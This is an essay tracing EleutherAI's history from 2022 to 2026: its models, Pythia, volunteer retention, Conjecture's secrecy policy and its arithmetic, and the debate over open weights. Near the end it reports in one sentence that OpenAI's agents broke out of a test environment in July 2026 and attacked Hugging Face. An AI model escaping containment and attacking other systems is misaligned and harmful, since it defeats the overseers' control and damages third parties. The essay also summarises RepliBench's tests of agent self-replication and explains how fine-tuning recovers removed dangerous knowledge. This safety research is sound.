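EleutherAI (2022) announced the model on 2 February and promised the weights for 9 February. It waited the week to thank CoreWeave, which had donated computing, by letting the company's GooseAI service offer the model first. The group did not usually announce release dates, and it spent the week rushing through testing and writing. Black observed that "4 of us combined can't sort a list of strings", even though the team had built a state-of-the-art model.

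The announcement originally reported that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse on LAMBADA and HellaSwag than FairSeq 13B, a smaller open model from Meta. EleutherAI later found that the code for merging the model's separately stored pieces had damaged its performance. The paper tested the unmerged model, which scored 72.0% on LAMBADA against FairSeq's 70.9%, but still did worse on HellaSwag, with 53.5% against 55.4%. Black and colleagues could not explain why, so the second retrospective goes too far in attributing both results to the bug. Across all 32 tests, GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq on 22 and worse on four, with six too close to call, which is a good but not astonishing result for a model with about 50% more parameters.

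A year later, EleutherAI was still getting questions about the model's disappointing scores. It had also learned how much scores depend on the testing method. On MMLU, grading a model on the text of the right answer instead of its letter raised the score by about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI's three published HellaSwag scores for GPT-J show the same problem: 66.1% alongside the model's weights, 36.5% in the GPT-NeoX-20B announcement and 51.8% in the paper.

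### The "identity crisis"

After the release, EleutherAI went quiet. In its second retrospective, it called April to July 2022 an "identity crisis" and said members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, which opened in March. Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the people who knew how to build image generators, and Biderman and her colleague Jonathan Tow were spending much of their time on BigScience.

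A few departures could do a lot of damage. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors, but its contributions list credits only five with building the training system. Black was the lead developer and also worked on the scaling experiments, the tokenizer and the evaluations.

Leahy and Biderman gave different explanations for why people left. Leahy had found that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them, and training a large model involves plenty of them. Biderman saw that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. The arrangement had worked very well for the volunteers who got jobs that paid for those skills, and for their new employers, but EleutherAI kept losing the people it had trained.

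Each departure also made the next one more likely. Many people came to the server to be near researchers doing interesting work. When those researchers left, the others looked for it elsewhere, and the server got even quieter. The main research EleutherAI led as an organisation in those months was a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, which members had developed in the spring of 2021 but had not written up at the time.

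Phang and colleagues finished their paper only a few months after this slump but did not mention that the group had nearly stopped. They wrote that EleutherAI had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations" of its early members, though they did warn that keeping volunteers committed was a challenge. Biderman, one of the five who wrote the paper, was by then working to rescue the group.

### Paying people

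She had turned down offers from language-model companies to keep working on open-source AI. She first wanted to get people doing research on the server again, so she opened a channel for her own project and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run theirs there too. She also helped contributors find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time. Much of the support came from Stability AI, which had hired away the image researchers.

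EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. It explained that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors", and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders, though Leahy joined the board. Biderman took charge with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit.

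The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Salaries made it easier to keep people, but they also made EleutherAI depend on donors, several of which sold AI services or the computing power used to run them.

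The institute has stayed small. In November 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers. That looks like a decline from the twenty-odd researchers it announced in 2023, although the announcement did not say whether all of them were on the payroll. The server is still public and still makes little distinction between staff and volunteers, but EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to watch. Laurence Golding, the web developer who became an author of the Pile paper, might not have contributed if he had been asked to do that.

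### From large models to Pythia

By the end of 2022 the group had also lost its original reason for building models. In February, GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest freely available language model. Ten months later it was in a three-way tie for sixth place, and the largest such model was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI had wanted these models to exist so that researchers could study them. Other organisations were now releasing them, so the group could move on to studying them.

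Biderman's own project, Pythia, was designed for this purpose. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, for a total of 16 models. Within each set, they trained every model on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps and then one every thousand steps. They also published tools for working out exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

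A researcher can therefore compare models that differ only in size, or follow one model as it learns, which a single finished model doesn't allow. Biderman and colleagues found that a model is no more likely to memorise a passage that comes late in training than one that comes early. They also retrained some models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the text, which reduced gender bias on one test. In another study, they found that models answered better when the relevant terms appeared often in the training data. This effect emerged only after 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training, and was clear only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

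Pythia drew more interest than the GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints, which nobody had seriously asked for. Two papers cited it within a week of its release in December 2022, and a dozen people wrote in to praise it. The smaller models were easier to run, and people could get the checkpoints without asking, but the careful design probably mattered more. Biderman and colleagues gave up some performance to keep the models consistent, which would have made little sense when EleutherAI was trying to catch up with GPT-3.

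Pythia was still in use in 2026, and EleutherAI still counted it among its core work. EleutherAI had added versions that start training from different random numbers, so that researchers can check whether a finding was a fluke of one run. In July 2026 the Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* showed between 1,000 and 1,600 downloads for each of nine such versions of a model with 14 million parameters. These counts are modest and don't show how many studies used the models, but a model this small has little use outside research.

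### A summer without a budget

Even after EleutherAI had paid staff, people with no research experience kept joining the server and offering to help, and it had no good way to get them started. A conversation about this in the off-topic channel led to the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), a programme in which volunteers work on a project under a mentor. The first one took place online in August 2025 and was organised at short notice with no budget.

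EleutherAI published a retrospective on the programme in May 2026. The organisers had expected about 100 applications and got more than 500 in two weeks. After what they called a "somewhat chaotic review process", they accepted 142 people for 12 projects proposed by researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and elsewhere. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 participants (70%) were still active. Some kept going for months afterwards, and by May 2026 at least four papers had been accepted at conference workshops, on subjects including continuing a piece of piano music and compressing audio for language models. Most of the participants involved had not published before.

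These are the first useful figures on how many of EleutherAI's volunteers stay, and they are better than the complaints of 2022 suggest. But the organisers had turned away more than two-thirds of the applicants, and each participant had a mentor's project to join, with a set end date. Volunteers on the server in 2021 had none of that. A month is also a much easier commitment than the year or more that GPT-NeoX-20B took. The retrospective reports that people who reached the end were satisfied and quotes five of them, but it does not report what the other 43 thought.

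The organisers admitted to "rookie mistakes" and wrote that they had taken steps to avoid them in 2026, but did not name the mistakes or the steps. On EleutherAI's page for the 2026 programme, *Summer of Open AI Research*, they still invite people with no research experience and promise to judge them on what they could contribute to a project. The organisers expected a smaller share of them to finish this time.

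## How the founders' paths on openness parted, 2022 to 2026

While EleutherAI was rebuilding itself around its public server, Leahy and Black were running Conjecture, a company that kept its research private. They had founded it with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a cryptocurrency software firm. Conjecture opened in London in March 2022, and Leahy announced it on 8 April. Its early staff were mostly former EleutherAI members, according to *Conjecture* (2022), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company raised roughly $10 million that year, mainly from commercial investors, including Nat Friedman, who also gave money to EleutherAI.

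Leahy wanted employees he could pay to do the boring work that volunteers avoided, and he wanted more control over what outsiders learned. Conjecture's rule was non-disclosure by default, so work stayed inside the company until someone decided it was safe to publish. Leahy thought alignment researchers were almost certain to stumble on ways of making AI more capable, since a model that does what its user wants is also more useful. In his 2022 interview he compared the rule to wearing a seat belt and said he expected to publish most of the company's interpretability work eventually.

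He had also heard that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to keep the Chinchilla paper secret and met resistance from colleagues who worked on capabilities. The story was hearsay, but it explains his aim of building a company where nobody's career would suffer for asking to keep something secret.

### How a secret worked at Conjecture

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, turned this aim into a procedure. It covered only information that might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Code that trains networks faster was an obvious example, but employees also had to hide Conjecture's use of, or even interest in, training techniques that others had already published, because the news might draw attention to them.

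Under the policy, every project was secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project could be shared with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research. Employees could discuss public projects with anyone, and the policy treated anything they wrote in places such as EleutherAI's open Discord channels as public.

A project's leader chose its secrecy level together with Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator". They considered what the project would reveal, where people had already written about it, and who needed to know. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. New technical work that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. Each secret or private project got an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more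 widely. Before anyone joined a secret project, all its members could object. Leahy settled any dispute and could veto even a unanimous choice. The policy also called for employees to discuss these projects in person where possible and avoid writing things down.

Publishing a secret project took two steps. First, all its members and Leahy had to agree to change it from secret to private. Then all the members had to agree to make it public, and Conjecture needed approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture had not decided who the outsiders would be, but it was considering Yudkowsky and three other alignment researchers. Any member of a project could therefore prevent its publication, whereas anyone on EleutherAI's server could publish an idea by typing it into a channel.

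Under the policy, Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, but could forgive honest mistakes. Leahy, the chief executive, decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour decided. Black was next in line after Alfour to be coordinator. In 2023, critics of the company objected that only Leahy could see everything, so employees might not know whether Conjecture was adding to the danger it had been founded to reduce. They also believed that Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel the policy.

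### Why thirty people cannot keep a secret

Conjecture justified its access lists with a calculation. If n people know a secret and each independently keeps it with probability p, the probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ.

| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

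Conjecture published the figures for 30 people and concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. It did not mention that the calculation assumes each person keeps or leaks a secret independently of the others. Colleagues who follow the same rules and fear the same dismissal tend to be similarly careful, which makes the true chance of keeping a secret higher than pⁿ. In the extreme case, where either everybody keeps quiet or nobody does, a secret shared with 30 people who are each 95% reliable is as safe as a secret shared with one of them. The published figures are therefore probably too pessimistic, although telling more people never makes a secret safer.

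The table also shows how the access lists could protect individual secrets. Suppose the company divides 30 people, each 95% reliable, into six projects of five. The chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21%, but each secret's chance of being kept rises from 21% to 77% because only five people know it. A single leak also exposes one project instead of all six.

An open server is much worse at keeping secrets, because its readers have not promised to keep them. Even if a server had only 100 readers, and each promised secrecy and was 99% reliable, a secret posted there would have little more than a one-in-three chance of staying secret. People who join later can also search the old messages. EleutherAI could still keep a discovery such as chain-of-thought prompting quiet for a while, presumably because the few people who knew about it kept it off the public channels. It could not protect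 the half-formed ideas that members posted every day, and those ideas were what made the server useful.

### Whether Leahy changed his mind

Leahy has said that his views on openness changed little, if at all. Replying to a question about Conjecture's launch in 2022, he wrote that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. He did call the new rule "a bit of change", and he admitted that working in public had caused the group difficulties with infohazards. In 2023 he wrote that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing".

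His earlier argument that the GPT-3 paper had done nearly all the damage supports this account. The belief that harm comes from revealing that a method works can justify both publishing GPT-J in 2021 and hiding even an interest in a training technique in 2022.

However, discussions at EleutherAI had been open unless somebody had a reason to close them, while at Conjecture they were closed by default. The default matters because people rarely argue about each case. EleutherAI had also built its large models to release them, while Conjecture said it would not normally release its own. The 2023 critics counted several reversals: Leahy had planned to release his GPT-2 copy, held it back, argued for releasing large models at EleutherAI and then adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company. They doubted that the latest position would last. A kinder reading is that his view of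 individual releases stayed fairly steady while he lost confidence that a public community could make such decisions well.

### From keeping secrets to seeking a ban

Leahy soon went beyond withholding his own company's work and began campaigning to limit what anyone could build. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, he was working with the non-profit ControlAI to press governments to halt AGI development.

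In March 2026 Connor Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's profile of him, *Connor Leahy*, gives his title as US Executive Director. The organisation wants governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI, which its *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Leahy leads its work in Washington, where ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

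In an August 2026 video, Leahy argued that superintelligence should be illegal worldwide and compared it to nuclear weapons. The blogger Tee Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, wrote that Leahy's central point was that superintelligence is "an adversary" and would destroy whichever country built it. Ashby's summary is excitable and second-hand, but the call for a ban matches ControlAI's published position. Some lawmakers now support a ban too, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first such bill in Congress.

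This campaign mainly opposes building superintelligence, not releasing model weights. Leahy's leading example in the video was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody outside OpenAI had their weights. Keeping weights private does not solve the problem if a developer cannot contain its own system, and Leahy's answer is that nobody should build such a system. A ban on superintelligence would not cover models like GPT-J and Pythia, so a person could consistently support both the ban and EleutherAI's releases.

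EleutherAI evidently saw no conflict when it named Leahy to the board of its new institute in early 2023, by which time he had been running Conjecture for a year. EleutherAI now describes him only as a founder and does not list its directors alongside its history, so it is unclear whether he is still on the board.

### Gao and Black

Leo Gao continued his alignment research at OpenAI, the company whose model he had set out to copy. In July 2022, Conjecture thanked him for feedback on its secrecy policy. Three months later, he and four co-authors published EleutherAI's paper in favour of working in public. He was evidently willing to help with both, though giving feedback on the policy does not mean he endorsed it.

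His later work shows how a company can be open about a method while keeping the model closed. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second network to break down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. They published the method, the code and trained networks for GPT-2. Outsiders could repeat the work on an open model, but they could not check the GPT-4 results without GPT-4's weights.

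Black at first stayed in interpretability, working with Lee Sharkey at Conjecture on the "polytope lens", which divides a network's possible internal states into regions and studies those regions instead of single neurons. He later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. There he was the lead author of *RepliBench* (2025), which uses 86 tasks to test whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers and keep running. None of the five models tested was a credible threat, but they could already do many of the steps. Like Gao's project, *RepliBench* was published safety research on models whose weights stayed private.

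### The case for openness

In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement for a series of US Senate roundtables in late 2023, Biderman argued that society should not rely on systems that only their developers and approved auditors can inspect. With an open model and open training data, writers can find out whether their work was used, and researchers can tell whether an answer is new or memorised. Companies could refuse requests for this information, and Biderman said they regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits.

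She also argued that closed models are no safer, because their dangers are only hidden. The filters on commercial models were easy to get around and, in her view, did more to make a model look safe than to make it safe. She was just as critical of products that claimed to recognise machine-written text, which nobody knew how to do reliably. The lack of a reliable method undercuts an older argument for release, made by the students who copied GPT-2 in 2019, that open models could be used to detect such text.

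Biderman's best example of the harm secrecy does was Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google described in June 2022 but did not release, so mathematicians could not use it. Academics who had worked with Google on Baldur, a system for formal proofs built on Minerva, lost access when the project ended. When Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. After EleutherAI released the new models, people at more than a dozen American universities got in touch.

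These are good reasons to release a mathematics model, which few people would expect to be useful to criminals, but they are weaker reasons to release a model that could help someone make a weapon. Biderman was right that users can get around a company's filters, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, and the company can no longer cut off their access. Her statement does not address that difference. It was also partly a request for the government to fund more open research of the kind EleutherAI did.

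Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, addressed the safety objection more directly in EleutherAI's second retrospective. She wrote that too many people who cared about alignment thought openness was bad for the world, either because it brought AGI closer or because it helped the wrong people. She understood this view but disagreed "pretty strongly". She did not set out a full argument, but she had an example in the Tuned Lens, a way of reading what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Biderman and two others had begun the project in early 2022, but it stalled when one of them left to start a company and the others were busy. Belrose, who had found EleutherAI through a friend, took it over and expanded it into several projects. She said she could not have done her research without the group's computers and volunteers.

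At Conjecture, a newcomer could hardly have picked up an abandoned secret project, because she wouldn't have known it existed. Secrecy also made the company's work hard to judge. In late 2022 Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow, and withheld many of the details as infohazards. Outside researchers asked for a concrete research path and the assumptions behind the plan, but as of mid-2023 they had received no answer. The details may have been dangerous, but critics could not tell whether the plan was dangerous or weak, and outsiders still cannot know whether the policy ever stopped a harmful discovery from spreading.

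### Open weights with something left out

EleutherAI has since worked on a problem that Biderman's statement passed over, which is whether a developer can release a model's weights without giving away dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested one approach. Developers usually leave such knowledge in the training text and then teach the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge is still in the weights, so a little further training can recover it. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the knowledge from the training text.

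The researchers focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Then they attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of material the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

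The filtered models could still use dangerous information that had been removed from their training data when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering suits knowledge that appears in identifiable documents. A general skill such as deceiving people or finding flaws in software would probably be much harder to filter out, because the relevant examples are everywhere. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the protection will matter most if the developers of much larger open models adopt it. EleutherAI now runs a programme on this kind of safety training with FAR.AI, another research non-profit.

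The approach departs from the group's early habits. The group wanted as much variety as it could get in the Pile, and the 2021 argument for release considered only two choices, publishing a whole model or withholding it. O'Brien and colleagues decided what to withhold before training began and could then publish the weights. EleutherAI has also become more careful about copyright. Biderman told the Senate that many organisations would like to be more open about their training data but feared the legal consequences, and the group's newer Common Pile contains only openly licensed text.

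### A four-month gap

Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would copy its policy, partly because researchers could share secrets more confidently if they all followed similar rules. By its own account, many people praised the policy but no other organisation publicly committed to anything like it. Alone, Conjecture could keep its own discoveries quiet, but it could not stop a rival from finding and publishing the same thing. Companies were becoming more secretive anyway, but without promising, as Conjecture had, to decide what to withhold on safety grounds. Biderman complained in 2023 that they were disclosing less and less about how they trained their models, and she blamed their incentives.

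By September 2026, the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, compared with a 23-month wait after the GPT-3 paper. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the change is large. If a company withholds its weights, people may be able to download something similar within a few months. That could still be enough time to fix software flaws or prepare other defences, but it is too short to pass most laws. This strengthens Leahy's case for limits on what anyone may build, since one company's limit on release soon stops mattering.

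The small gap between open models and the frontier also weakens the objection to most of EleutherAI's own releases, because a model with a few billion parameters adds little to what a malicious user can already get and remains useful to researchers. But the small gap also removes a reassurance the group could give in 2021, that models of the size it released had already existed for a year without a catastrophe. An open model that trails the frontier by four months may have abilities that nobody has had a year to study. If those abilities turn out to be dangerous, its developer cannot take the model back, so any safeguard has to be in the weights before release.
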